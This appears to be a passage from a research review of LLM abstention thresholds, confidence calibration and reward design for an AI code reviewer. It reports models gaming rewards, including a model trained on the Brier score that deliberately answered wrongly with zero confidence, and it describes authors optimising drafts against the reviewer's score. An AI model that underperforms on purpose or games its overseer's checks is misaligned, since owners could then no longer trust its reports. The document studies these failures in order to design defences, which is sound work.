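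The abstention rate at a single threshold is even weaker evidence. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Dongsun Moon gave OLMo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, 200 obscure factual questions with a threshold of 0.75. The model answered only 24 and got them all wrong, although its 88% abstention rate looks cautious. In *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Ravikumar (2026) proposes that leaderboards report abstention rates, three-valued scores and calibration, but an owner would still need to vary the threshold to find out whether abstention follows it.

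### Twelve open models

Moon ran both checks on 12 checkpoints, or saved versions, from three training stages of OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, which are open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts stated Kalai and colleagues' rule after each of 1,000 short factual questions. On 500 of these questions, Moon also tested adding a line that told the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain". The table shows the percentage of the 500 questions on which models abstained. It also includes some larger models that Moon tested separately.

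| Model | No line: no rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 | With line: no rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 | 4 | 24 | 20 | 19 | 54 | 93 | 91 | 92 |
| OLMo 3 7B, final version | 12 | 80 | 70 | 68 | 58 | 97 | 97 | 98 |
| Tulu 3 8B, final version | 2 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 23 | 82 | 76 | 78 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 6 | 17 | 16 | 14 | 18 | 38 | 40 | 41 |
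| Qwen3-14B | 7 | 19 | 17 | 19 | 42 | 63 | 66 | 66 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 6 | 40 | 36 | 37 | 90 | 97 | 98 | 98 |

At a threshold of 0.75, the extra line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 without it, although a higher threshold should increase abstention.

The models also reversed decisions. Without the line, an average of 13.5% of questions got decisions across five thresholds that no fixed estimate of the model's chances could produce. The share was 40.1% for the final version of OLMo 3. Moon notes that the stated threshold might itself change a model's estimate, which would also produce reversals.

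Reversals were rare with the line, and the flat abstention rate has a more charitable explanation. A model that puts its chance of being right below 50% on almost every question should abstain on almost all of them at every threshold tested. OLMo 3's final version behaved as if it put its chance below 50% on 483 of the 500 questions, and when it had to answer those, it was right only 32% of the time. Across the 12 checkpoints, however, better estimates of the chance of being right would have justified answering 46% of the questions at a threshold of 0.5.

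An abstention rate of 93% also leaves little room for an increase, but four of the other models abstained on only 38–66% of questions with the line, and their rates rose by at most 3.4 percentage points.

### How wording changes abstention

Moon tried several other wordings at the same threshold of 0.75.

| Prompt | Average abstention |
|---|---|
| Rule, with a request to keep the reply to a few words | 9% |
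| Answer only if more than 75% sure, otherwise abstain | 10% |
| Original rule | 20% |
| Rule stated as a 3-point penalty for mistakes | 24% |
| Rule reworded so that "I don't know" earns 0.75 points | 35% |
| Permission to say "I don't know", with no threshold | 55% |
| Original rule with the "I abstain" line | 91% |

The prompts in this table that state a threshold all imply the same one, yet their abstention rates range from 9% to 91%. The "I abstain" line both names abstention as a reply and restricts the format, so the experiment cannot fully separate those effects. The effect probably comes from naming the reply, because a request for brevity on its own reduced abstention.

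Under the original rule, all 12 checkpoints scored below zero at a threshold of 0.75, so each would have done better by always abstaining. OLMo 2 32B scored 0.33 points per question, but it also did not abstain more often as the threshold rose, so its positive score is not evidence that it followed the rule.

### Supplying the probability

A model might ignore the threshold because it cannot estimate its own chance of being right. To test this, Moon showed the models their own answers to 50 questions, stated the probability that each answer was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. The stated probabilities ran from 20% to 95%.

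When a prompt gives a probability of 80%, a model that follows the rule gives the answer at a threshold of 0.5 and withholds it at 0.9. Moon measured how much the chance of giving the answer dropped when the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.9, using probabilities between those thresholds. He then subtracted the drop at 20%, 40% and 95%, where the correct choice is the same at both thresholds. A model that follows the rule exactly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037.

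Among the four final versions, OLMo 3 responded most to the stated threshold, with a score of 0.093. Moon fitted a curve to the model's choices and found that it switched from abstaining to answering at probabilities of 0.55, 0.64 and 0.68 for stated thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. On that curve, the model has about a 76% chance of giving an answer with a stated probability of 80% when the threshold is 0.5, and a 64% chance when it is 0.9. If the model followed the thresholds, these chances would be 100% and 0%.

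Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 gave their own estimate of whether the answer was right about as much weight as the threshold in the prompt. When the models had no actual question and answer to judge, the average score rose to 0.182, and Tulu 3's versions scored 0.30–0.51. The models could make some use of the threshold in an abstract problem but hardly used it when judging a real answer.

Larger models did better on this test, with Qwen3-14B scoring 0.46 and Phi-4 scoring 0.31. But their ability did not carry over to ordinary questions, where they had to judge their own chances. With the "I abstain" line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased abstention by only 3.4 points for Qwen3-14B and 2.6 points for Phi-4.

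### A threshold outside the model

Moon also had the models answer every question and then say whether each answer was true. A program used graded answers to recalibrate the probability of "True" and kept an answer only if the recalibrated probability exceeded the threshold. This method passes both checks automatically, because the program compares the same probability with every threshold.

The table compares this program with the prompt containing the "I abstain" line, averaged over the 12 checkpoints. The lead is in points per 100 questions.

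| Threshold | Coverage: prompt / program | Answers right: prompt / program | Program's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% / 46% | 82% / 71% | 13.4 | 9.8 to 16.4 |
| 0.75 | 9% / 17% | 84% / 82% | 1.6 | −1.6 to 4.0 |
| 0.9 | 8% / 4% | 81% / 89% | 6.3 | 1.3 to 10.9 |

The program was clearly better at 0.5, mainly because it answered more questions. When Moon compared the two methods at equal coverage, he found no clear difference in how well they chose which questions to answer. The result at 0.75 is uncertain. Regrading about three answers per checkpoint would erase the lead at 0.9.

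These figures use labels from the same set of questions as the test, although the program never used a question's own label to set its probability. When Moon recalibrated on TriviaQA and applied the result to PopQA, a different set of factual questions, the program answered 29% of questions at a threshold of 0.75. It scored below always abstaining and 28 points per 100 questions below the prompt. When calibrated on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the program was too cautious, but it still beat the prompt at 0.5 and roughly matched it at 0.75. An outside threshold therefore gives the owner control over coverage, but the quality of the abstentions depends on how closely the labelled items match the new ones.

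Recalibration was essential even when the dataset stayed the same. Using the raw probability of "True" with a threshold of 0.75 gave an average score of −40 points per 100 questions.

### Training a model to follow stated thresholds

Prompting might fail simply because nobody has trained the model to use a threshold. Moon tested this by fine-tuning OLMo 3 on 2,276 TriviaQA questions. Some prompts gave a threshold of 0.5 or 0.9, while others required an answer or stated no rule. When the prompt gave a threshold, the target was to answer if the recalibrated probability exceeded it and to say "I don't know" otherwise.

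The model did not learn to interpolate. It answered 31% of questions at a threshold of 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, which was absent from training and where it should have answered more. It answered 4% at 0.6 and 1% at 0.75, where its score was indistinguishable from that of always abstaining. One likely reason is that only 3.3% of the training targets at 0.9 were answers, so training gave the model one example of a selective policy and one of almost total abstention.

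A second model, trained at 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, did better. It answered 64% of questions at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, and it reversed decisions on 0.1% of questions, compared with 14.6% for the earlier model. It also scored higher than always abstaining would have at 0.4 and 0.6, two values that were not in its training data.

The model still failed a test that Moon had fixed in advance. At thresholds absent from training, its decisions should have matched the outside program's decisions at the same threshold better than the program's decisions at a neighbouring trained threshold, and they never did. This test measures whether the model learned the training rule, so failing it does not prove that the model ignored the threshold. The improvement comes from a single training run, which also used 50% more examples, so the extra thresholds may not be the only cause.

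Both models mostly stopped abstaining after a small change to the prompt. At a threshold of 0.75, asking for a reply of a few words raised coverage from 1% to about 93% in the model trained on two thresholds, and the model trained on four also answered 93%. An owner who adds a harmless formatting instruction to a reviewer's prompt could likewise make it abstain far less often.

Results also depend on the starting model. After the two-threshold training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.088 points per question at a threshold of 0.75, up from −0.054, though this too was a single run. On OLMo 3, the outside program scored above zero at every threshold tested from 0.3 to 0.75, and slightly below zero at 0.9. At 0.75, it averaged −0.04 with 100 labelled answers, 0.02 with 200 and 0.04 with all 2,540, so a few hundred labels gave much of the benefit.

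### Frontier models

Kalai and colleagues tested four much stronger models on the 4,326 factual questions of SimpleQA, and all four abstained more as the threshold rose. The table shows average scores per question. The threshold stated in the penalty-9 prompt is 0.9.

| Model | Penalty 1, not stated | Penalty 1, stated | Penalty 3, stated | Penalty 9, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | −0.05 | −1.50 |
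| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

Stating a penalty of 1 improved every model's score, so the models made some use of it. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four would have done better by always abstaining. Gemini 3 Pro scored −1.50 at a penalty of 9, which means it answered between 17% and 25% of the questions wrongly, even though the prompt told it to abstain when it was less than 90% confident. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

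The wording was the same, so the difference from Moon's results probably comes from the models. On a sample of similar questions, none of Moon's four final versions abstained detectably more at 0.9 than at 0.75. In three model families, the larger model also responded more to the threshold when Moon supplied the probability.

Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple outside check. The model answered twice, then judged whether its two answers were consistent, and abstained if they were not. The check raised the scores of all four models at every penalty. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score rose from 0.18 to 0.30.

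### Other studies of stated prices

Several studies found that abstention responds too weakly to the penalty for errors. Moon reports that the RiskEval study (2026) found almost the same abstention rate across stated penalties, and that applying a threshold to the models' stated confidence afterwards improved their scores. Moon's own checkpoints were only 6 percentage points more likely to answer when their stated confidence was above the threshold than when it was below, and even that result depended on how he graded the replies. He also cites an experiment by Kumaran and colleagues (2026) in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of only 10%. Models can therefore abstain too much when the penalty for errors is low, as well as too little when it is high.

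Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, reached a seemingly different conclusion. Their prompts asked models to state their confidence, announced payoffs and listed principles such as truthfulness and humility. The announced reward for abstaining most affected which questions the models answered. Moon interprets this to mean that whether abstaining earns a reward matters more than how large the reward is, which would fit his own results.

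Chow's rule also predicts part of this difference. With a penalty of 1 and a reward of 0.4 for abstaining, the threshold is (0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.7. A small increase in the abstention reward raises the threshold by 0.5 times the increase, while the same increase in the penalty raises it by only 0.15 times.

Telling GPT-5 mini the payoffs did not ensure that it followed them. When a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 1 and abstaining earned 0.4, it answered 56% of PopQA questions and got 35.5% of those answers wrong. Its answers therefore averaged 0.29 points, less than it would have earned by abstaining. A plain instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain happened to suit these payoffs better. With that instruction, the model answered 29% of questions and averaged 0.56 points per answer. Given the same instruction, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70% of questions and Llama 3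 8B answered 0.2%, so an owner cannot assume that a prompt tuned on one model will work on another.

In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) removed the correct option from multiple-choice mathematics questions and told models to abstain if no option was valid. On questions it had previously solved every time, GPT-5 mini still chose a wrong option in 13.1%, 12.8% and 13.2% of cases at penalties of 0.5, 1 and 2. When the prompt stated the penalty but did not mention that all the options might be wrong, the rate at a penalty of 1 rose to 23.5%.

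This is weaker evidence than it appears that models ignore penalties. A correct answer earned 4 points, so under the three penalties a model should answer if its confidence exceeds only 11%, 20% and 33%, respectively. A model that is 60% sure of a wrong option should therefore choose it under all three. The instruction had a clearer effect, since naming the possibility reduced errors in all six models tested.

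Wording can also make a model abstain on questions it could answer. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) added an "Unknown" option to true-or-false logic questions that all had a definite answer. Three models chose it on an average of 34.5% of questions, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. An unrelated word such as "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect as "Unknown". The extra option made little difference on ordinary four-option questions.

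When Ling and colleagues removed the option to abstain and asked again, the models got about 66% of the questions they had abstained on right, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers treat these abstentions as a bias. That is fair when no penalty is stated, but if an owner sets a threshold of 0.9, abstaining on questions with a 66% chance of success would be correct. The random-word result is harder to justify, because the presence of an option should not change a model's chance of being right.

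### Where to put the price

These results are evidence against relying on a price stated in a single model's prompt. Most attempts to train such a model have the same problem, including those by Mohamadi and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues. Moon's four-threshold model is the main evidence that training can work, but it stopped abstaining when given a formatting instruction.

An owner who changes the price often should have the model report its confidence and apply the threshold outside the model. Changing the price then cannot cause reversals, though the labelled examples still have to match the work.

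Training a separate model for each penalty is worth considering if the penalty is high and stable and the owner can afford the training. Mohamadi and colleagues' separate models outperformed thresholded (but not recalibrated) confidence by the most at a high penalty, and Moon accepts that his results do not rule out this option. Separate models can still disagree on individual items, so the model trained for a higher penalty may approve a change that the model trained for a lower penalty escalates.

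An owner who still prefers a stated price should test it first. The reviewer should reply with one of three fixed words. In Moon's experiments, more than a third of abstentions without the "I abstain" line were not explicit in the first sentence, and graders disagreed on how to count them. The owner should also have the reviewer judge the same changes several times at one threshold to see how often its decisions vary by chance. With random sampling, OLMo 3 made the same decision in all five attempts on only 45% of questions. Raising the threshold should then lower coverage without causing more reversals than chance does, and a harmless change of wording should make little difference.

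## Whether reported uncertainty stays truthful under optimization

A threshold outside the model works only if the reviewer's confidence reports are truthful, and two pressures can distort them. Training rewards the reviewer for its reports, so it may learn to state whatever confidence scores well. The people or models that write the work may also revise it until the reviewer approves it with high confidence, which can mislead the owner even if the reviewer never changes.

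### Why a proper score alone can reward failure

A proper scoring rule gives a model the highest expected reward for honestly reporting its confidence in its answer, but it doesn't ensure that the answer is good. If the reward is 1 minus the Brier score and the model honestly reports its probability q of answering correctly, its average reward is 1 − q(1 − q), a U-shaped curve with a minimum of 0.75 at q = 0.5. A model with a 30% chance of being right averages 0.79, but it would get 1 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting a confidence of 0. When q is below 0.5, every small loss of accuracy raises the reward, so training can gradually push accuracy towards zero. When q is above 0.5, a small loss of accuracy lowers the reward, but a certain failure reported with zero confidence still scores higher than an honest attempt, which averages only 0.91 at q = 0.9.

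The remedy is a bonus w for a correct answer. The average reward at accuracy q becomes wq + 1 − q(1 − q), and its slope is w − 1 + 2q. If w is at least 1, the slope is never negative, so higher accuracy always raises the average reward. The table shows how much more reward an honest attempt receives than a deliberate failure.

| Chance of being right | No bonus | Bonus of 0.5 | Bonus of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
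| 0.1 | −0.09 | −0.04 | +0.01 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | −0.06 | +0.09 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0 | +0.25 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | +0.36 | +0.81 |

With a bonus of 0.5, failing on purpose gives a higher expected reward than trying on every question where the chance of success is below one half. The reward that Damani and colleagues use in RLCR has a bonus of 1, the smallest that removes this incentive.

### Conditions for a reward that a model cannot game

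Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, extend this argument to any reward that depends on the stated confidence. A correct answer given with confidence c earns f(c), and a wrong one earns g(c). They require that reporting the true probability of being correct maximizes the average reward, and that the average reward for an honest report never falls as the model becomes more accurate.

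The average reward for an honest report is q × f(q) + (1 − q) × g(q). A small rise in q changes it in two ways. It turns some wrong answers into right ones, which adds f(q) − g(q) per unit of accuracy. It also changes the report, but this has no effect to first order because the report was already the best one. Accuracy therefore pays as long as a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at the same confidence. Since f rises with confidence and g falls, it is enough to check this at the lowest confidence. In full, the conditions are:

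- f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c, which makes the true probability a stationary point
- this common value is never positive, which makes that point a maximum
- f(c) is at least g(c) as c approaches 0

For the Brier score with a bonus w, a right answer at zero confidence earns w − 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so w must be at least 1 for the right answer to earn no less than the wrong one. Rewards formed by averaging ternary rewards over many thresholds always meet this condition, because right and wrong answers both earn 0 at zero confidence.

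Under the logarithmic score, the penalty on a right answer grows without limit as its stated confidence approaches zero, so no finite bonus is large enough. Designers can avoid this by limiting the range of confidence that can be reported. If the lowest allowed confidence is about 0.5%, a bonus of about 5.3 is enough.

### What models did under rewards they could game

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, with several of these rewards. The table shows results on BigMath, a set of mathematics problems.

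| Reward | Correct | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 67.4% | 0.317 | 0.53 |
| Brier score only | 0.01% | 0.005 | too few correct answers |
| Brier score, bonus of 0.5 | 67.1% | 0.039 | 0.84 |
| Brier score, bonus of 1 | 66.8% | 0.024 | 0.82 |

The model trained on the Brier score alone got almost every problem wrong but had the best calibration in the table, because it had learned to state a confidence of 0 almost every time. The grading program treated 0 as roughly 0.005, which accounts for the whole calibration error.

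The bonus of 0.5 did no visible damage on BigMath, but it did on DeepMath, a set of harder mathematics problems, and on a modified version of HotpotQA. The researchers made the HotpotQA questions easy, medium or hard by removing none, one or both of the relevant sources. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Reward | HotpotQA: easy | Medium | Hard | DeepMath: easy | Medium | Hard |
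|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 | 53.1 | 39.4 | 41.9 |
| Brier score, bonus of 0.5 | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Brier score, bonus of 1 | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 | 51.1 | 38.0 | 39.8 |

On HotpotQA, the model lost about a sixth of its correct answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, as the theory predicts. On DeepMath, it stopped trying altogether. The theory doesn't explain why performance held up on BigMath, where the model solved only about a third of the hard problems and would also have gained by failing on many of them. Evidently, a model trained under a bad incentive doesn't always learn to exploit it, and Tan and colleagues leave open when it does.

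Models that gamed the reward sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. In effect, the bonus of 0.5 let them abstain for a reward of 0, which set an abstention threshold of 0.5 that nobody had chosen. A program that applies the owner's threshold afterwards cannot recover answers the model never tried to find.

Such failures are easy to miss because they look like self-knowledge. *Prospective Hindsight* (2026) sorts an agent's attempts by whether it expected to succeed and whether it did. It counts both expected successes and expected failures as calibrated, and labels the expected failures "calibrated incompetence". Overall accuracy may not reveal the problem either, since Tan and colleagues point out that it can rise during training while the model gives up on some questions.

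A reward can meet all the conditions and still push errors in reported confidence in one direction. Suppose a model reports confidence c, earning c if its answer is right and c + ln(1 − c) if it is wrong. If the true probability of being right is 0.8, reporting 0.9 loses 0.039 on average compared with the honest report, while reporting 0.7 loses only 0.019. A model that cannot estimate its chances exactly therefore does better by erring low. That suits an owner who fears wrong approvals, but accuracy may suffer. On DeepMath, models trained with this reward answered only 33%, 23% and 29% of questions correctly on the three levels, well below the results for the Brier score with a bonus of 1. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares five proper scores as training rewards and likewise notes that honesty is optimal under all of them but they emphasize different ranges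 of probability.

### Two possible verdicts

A code reviewer that must say "approve" or "reject" can be certain of giving the wrong verdict only if it is certain of the right one. It is therefore less able to fail on purpose than a model answering an open question, which can always find an answer that is certainly wrong.

Suppose the reviewer gives a change a 5% chance of being acceptable. It can reject with a confidence of 0.95 or approve with a confidence of 0.05. Both reports carry the same information and have the same expected Brier penalty, 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, so the reviewer gains nothing by approving. It can raise its expected score only by finding evidence that moves its probability away from 0.5.

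However, the Brier score alone gives the reviewer no reason to prefer the plain form. Whether this matters depends on the program that reads the reports. If the program converts every report into the probability that the change is acceptable, it gets 0.05 either way and rejects. If it only compares the stated confidence with a threshold, it escalates the disguised rejection to an engineer unnecessarily. Any positive bonus w for a correct verdict makes the plain rejection score higher, by 0.9w on average, so the weight does not have to reach 1.

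The weight of 1 becomes necessary again whenever the reviewer can give an answer that is sure to be marked wrong. It might return an unreadable verdict, or, if the grader requires it to name the fault in a rejected change, it could invent an absurd one and report a confidence of 0. Since a weight of 1 does no harm when there are only two possible verdicts, the owner may as well use it in every case.

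This argument rests on the formulas. Tan and colleagues tried to remove yes-or-no, true-or-false and multiple-choice questions from DeepMath, partly because to grade a yes-or-no answer fairly, one often has to check a proof. The most dramatic failures they report therefore come from questions unlike those that call for a two-way verdict.

### Noisy outcomes and overconfident reasoning

Training can damage calibration even when the reward is proper and the model has no way to fail on purpose. In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) trained a model to state each team's chance of winning during American football games. Rewarding each forecast by its Brier score against the actual result made calibration worse. They say this happened because a single result is a noisy target and because the training step corrupts the reasoning that the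 model writes before its forecast.

The noise in the score is large compared with the differences the model has to learn. If the true probability is 0.7, reporting 0.8 instead of 0.7 lowers the score by 0.01 on average, but on a single outcome it raises the score by 0.05 if the event happens and lowers it by 0.15 if it does not. The average difference reaches twice its standard error only after about 340 outcomes. With fewer, chance can make exaggeration score better and so train the model to exaggerate.

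Singh and colleagues scored each forecast against the share of past games that teams won from a similar position, instead of a single game's result. If that share is 0.7, reporting 0.8 loses 0.01 every time. They also kept training from adjusting the reasoning, either by having the model forecast directly or by excluding the reasoning text from the update. With this training, a 7-billion-parameter model that forecast directly was as well calibrated as the betting market and better calibrated than a frontier model with no special training. The two models had the same Brier score, so to offset its poorer calibration, the frontier model must have been better at telling likely wins from unlikely ones.

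An owner could copy the first repair by grouping similar audited changes and rewarding the reviewer for reporting confidence close to each group's share of right verdicts. But a share based on 20 audits is typically off by about 0.1, so small groups would make the reward noisy again. Singh and colleagues distinguish their problem, in which the outcome depends partly on chance, from one in which an answer is already right or wrong. Reviewing is closer to the second kind, so the repair may matter less there.

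Training on single outcomes can also work. In *Outcome-Based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on prediction-market questions matched or surpassed frontier models such as o1 in accuracy, and its calibration improved greatly.

The second cause also appears in work on models that make decisions. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) compared reinforcement learning on checkable answers with training on examples. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy more, but training on examples gave better calibrated confidence. They attributed the poorer calibration to the model's reasoning. The model writes an argument for one side before it gives its decision, and the argument's overconfidence carries over to the probability it assigns that side. Their method directly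 regulates the probability of the decision word during training. A code reviewer that writes a page explaining why a change is safe could be overconfident for the same reason.

Given these difficulties, it is unclear whether the reports should be trained at all. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) recommends comparing training on a proper score with fitting a separate calibrator afterwards, using the same data, model and computing budget for both.

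### Calibration, discrimination and sincerity

"Truthful" could mean that a model's reports are calibrated, that they discriminate (right verdicts tend to get higher reported confidence than wrong ones), or that they are sincere. A sincere report expresses whatever the model internally represents about its chance of being right.

Suppose a code reviewer is right on 95% of one half of the changes and on 65% of the other half.

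- One version reports 0.8 on everything, so it is calibrated but does not discriminate. If it can tell the two halves apart internally, it is not sincere either.
- Another reports 0.99 on the first half and 0.85 on the second. It discriminates but is overconfident, and it may be entirely sincere.
- A third reports 0.95 and 0.65, but only because training taught it to lower its report on long changes, which happened to be the harder ones. It passes tests of calibration and discrimination without reporting any estimate of its own.

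The first two have almost the same Brier score, 0.160 and 0.158, so the owner cannot tell from that score alone which problem they have. The second is easier to repair, because the owner can use audits to correct 0.99 to 0.95 and 0.85 to 0.65. Recalibration cannot repair the first, because it cannot separate changes that all received the same report.

Training often improves calibration by teaching the model little more than its average success rate. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter agent to state its confidence at each step of household tasks in a text-based simulator. Its average confidence fell from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16, closer to its success rate of 0.057. The paper attributes much of the improvement in calibration to the agent learning this rate. Discrimination also improved, but less, with AUROC rising by 0.05 to 0.10 depending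 on the reward.

Sincerity matters to an owner mainly when the type of work changes. The third reviewer's reports stop being accurate as soon as authors start writing long, simple changes. Reports based on the reviewer's assessment of each change are more likely to stay accurate. But researchers can't observe a model's estimate directly, so they have to infer it from the model's choices or internal activations.

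### Confidence as commitment

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) asked models a question, then asked for their confidence in the answer. He then showed them the answer again and let them choose between giving it to a user and saying "I don't know". He measured how well the earlier confidence predicted whether the answer was right, and how well it predicted whether the model chose to give it.

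Stated confidence predicted the choice better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC that was 0.16 higher on average across eight models, four sets of questions and several prompts. Kumaran also tested the recalibrated probability that the models gave to the answer option itself. In the four models that answered without reasoning first, this probability predicted the choice and correctness about equally well. It also identified correct answers better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.62–0.80 compared with 0.51–0.68.

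A model's stated confidence may predict whether it abstains better than whether it is correct, but this gap alone does not show that the confidence contains anything besides an estimate of correctness. Suppose a model honestly estimates its chance of being right and abstains whenever the estimate is below 0.6. Its confidence then predicts its choices perfectly, but predicts correctness only as well as the model can estimate it.

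Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that the answer probability could explain and tested what was left. If stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder should have predicted nothing. It still predicted the choice (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (AUROC 0.49). This test assumes that the answer probability captures most of the model's evidence about correctness. That is plausible for the models that did not reason first but doubtful for the reasoning models, where stated confidence predicted correctness better than the answer probability did in four of seven comparisons. The gap appeared in both groups.

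Evidence from the model's activations supports the same conclusion. Kumaran fitted two probes to Gemma 4 31B's activations just after it had answered, before it was told it would have to choose whether to abstain. One probe predicted that choice with an AUROC of 0.94, and the other predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.66. The probes relied on almost unrelated directions in the activations. Pushing the activations along a direction specific to stated confidence changed how often the model abstained.

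Stated confidence still identified right answers better than chance, and the models abstained more often on wrong answers than on right ones in every test. But a code reviewer of this kind would report 0.95 partly because it is disposed to stand by its verdict. Its reported confidence is therefore more useful for predicting what the reviewer will do than for deciding which verdicts an engineer should check. Kumaran tested models as their developers released them, so the result may not hold after training with a reward such as RLCR's. He suggests that ordinary training may reward a cautious or assured manner without tying it to correctness, but his experiments do not identify the cause.

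### Revising the work until the reviewer approves

The second pressure can arise without any change in the reviewer. Suppose half of the features a team must build are easy and half are hard. Authors' drafts are acceptable 90% of the time for easy features and 10% of the time for hard ones. The reviewer gives a high report to 80% of acceptable drafts and 5% of unacceptable ones, whatever the feature.

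If authors submit one draft per feature, 500 of every 1,000 drafts are acceptable. 400 of the acceptable drafts and 25 of the unacceptable ones get a high report. Since 400 of the 425 drafts with a high report are acceptable, a calibrated reviewer states a 0.94 probability that each is acceptable, which is above the approval threshold of 0.9.

If authors write a new draft after each low report and stop at the first high one, the reviewer still reports 0.94. The last column applies the usual penalties of 10 for a wrong approval and 1 for an escalation.

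| Drafts allowed per feature | Hard features among approvals | Approvals that are acceptable | Owner's cost per approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 94% | 0.59 |
| 3 | 25% | 90% | 0.96 |
| 5 | 33% | 88% | 1.23 |
| 10 | 42% | 84% | 1.57 |
| 20 | 48% | 82% | 1.77 |

With five drafts, approving the work already leaves the owner worse off than escalating all of it. Each draft is as good as before, but extra attempts raise the share of approved drafts that are for hard features. This happens because most easy features get a high report on the first attempt, while hard ones usually need several. When a hard feature does get a high report, its draft is acceptable only 64% of the time.

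Picking the best-scoring draft leads to overconfidence because the reviewer's calibration averages over easy and hard features without distinguishing them, and repeated attempts favour the features on which it is wrong. If all features were equally hard and the drafts were independent, 94% of drafts with this report would be acceptable, however many others the author had discarded.

An owner who knows the number of attempts has much of the information the reviewer is missing. In the example, work that gets a high report has a 94% chance of being acceptable if it is a first draft, 87% if it is a second, and 66% if it is a fifth. An owner with a threshold of 90% should therefore approve only first drafts and escalate the rest. This works only if the owner can see every attempt, and an author who can run a private copy of the reviewer could submit the twentieth draft as the first.

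Directed revision is more dangerous than writing fresh drafts. Suppose 5 of the 1,000 ordinary drafts contain a kind of fault that the reviewer never detects, and they always get a high report. These 5 drafts lower the share of acceptable work among high reports from 94% to 93%, which is too small a change for an audit of a few hundred approvals to detect. An author who learns to produce only drafts of this kind will always get a high report, though none of the work is acceptable.

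An author may keep the edits that raise the score without intending to deceive anyone. If the author is a model and its training reward includes the reviewer's confidence, training reinforces whatever raises that confidence, whether or not it improves the work. When developers train models against an imperfect score, the score often keeps rising after true quality has started to fall. Explanations attached to the work are one likely way to raise the reviewer's confidence without improving the work. Yaldiz and colleagues found that a model's own arguments can make it overconfident, and an author's arguments might do the same.

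An owner can reduce the optimization pressure on the reviewer's reported confidence by keeping it out of the author's training reward, or by giving authors the reviewer's comments without its score. Authors can still learn from the comments what the reviewer notices, so the owner also has to audit the final, selected work. The owner can't use labels from ordinary drafts to measure how reliable the reported confidence is after many rounds of revision.

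### Tests for untruthful reports

To find out whether a reviewer fails on purpose, the owner should track its accuracy at each difficulty level during training and compare it with that of a copy trained on correctness alone. In the experiments by Tan and colleagues, calibration error did not reveal the problem, even though accuracy on the harder questions fell by more than half. A growing number of wrong verdicts with confidence near 0 is also a warning sign.

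The easiest way to test discrimination is to compare a trained reviewer's reported confidence with a constant report of the average success rate. The reviewer should have a lower Brier score than the constant report and an AUROC clearly above 0.5.

If a reviewer chooses between two verdicts, its owner can ask it in separate runs for the probability that a change is acceptable and the probability that it is not. The two should add up to about 1. If they add up to 1.4, the reviewer's answers depend partly on which verdict it was asked about.

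The owner can test whether reported confidence is truthful by varying the stated penalty for a wrong approval. The reviewer reports its confidence in the same verdicts under two prompts, one stating a penalty of 2 and the other a penalty of 50. The larger penalty should affect only the threshold for approval, not the reported probability that a verdict is correct. If reported confidence falls when the penalty rises, it reflects the reviewer's willingness to commit to the verdict. The reviewer may also treat the penalty as a hint that the change under review is risky, so the prompts should explain that the penalty was assigned at random.

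The owner can repeat Kumaran's procedure on audited changes without access to the model's internals. The owner collects a confidence for each verdict, later asks the reviewer whether to send or withhold the verdict, and compares how well the confidence predicts that choice with how well it predicts the audit result. An honest estimate combined with a threshold can produce a gap between the two, so the owner should also check whether another signal, such as agreement among repeated reviews, predicts correctness better than the stated confidence.

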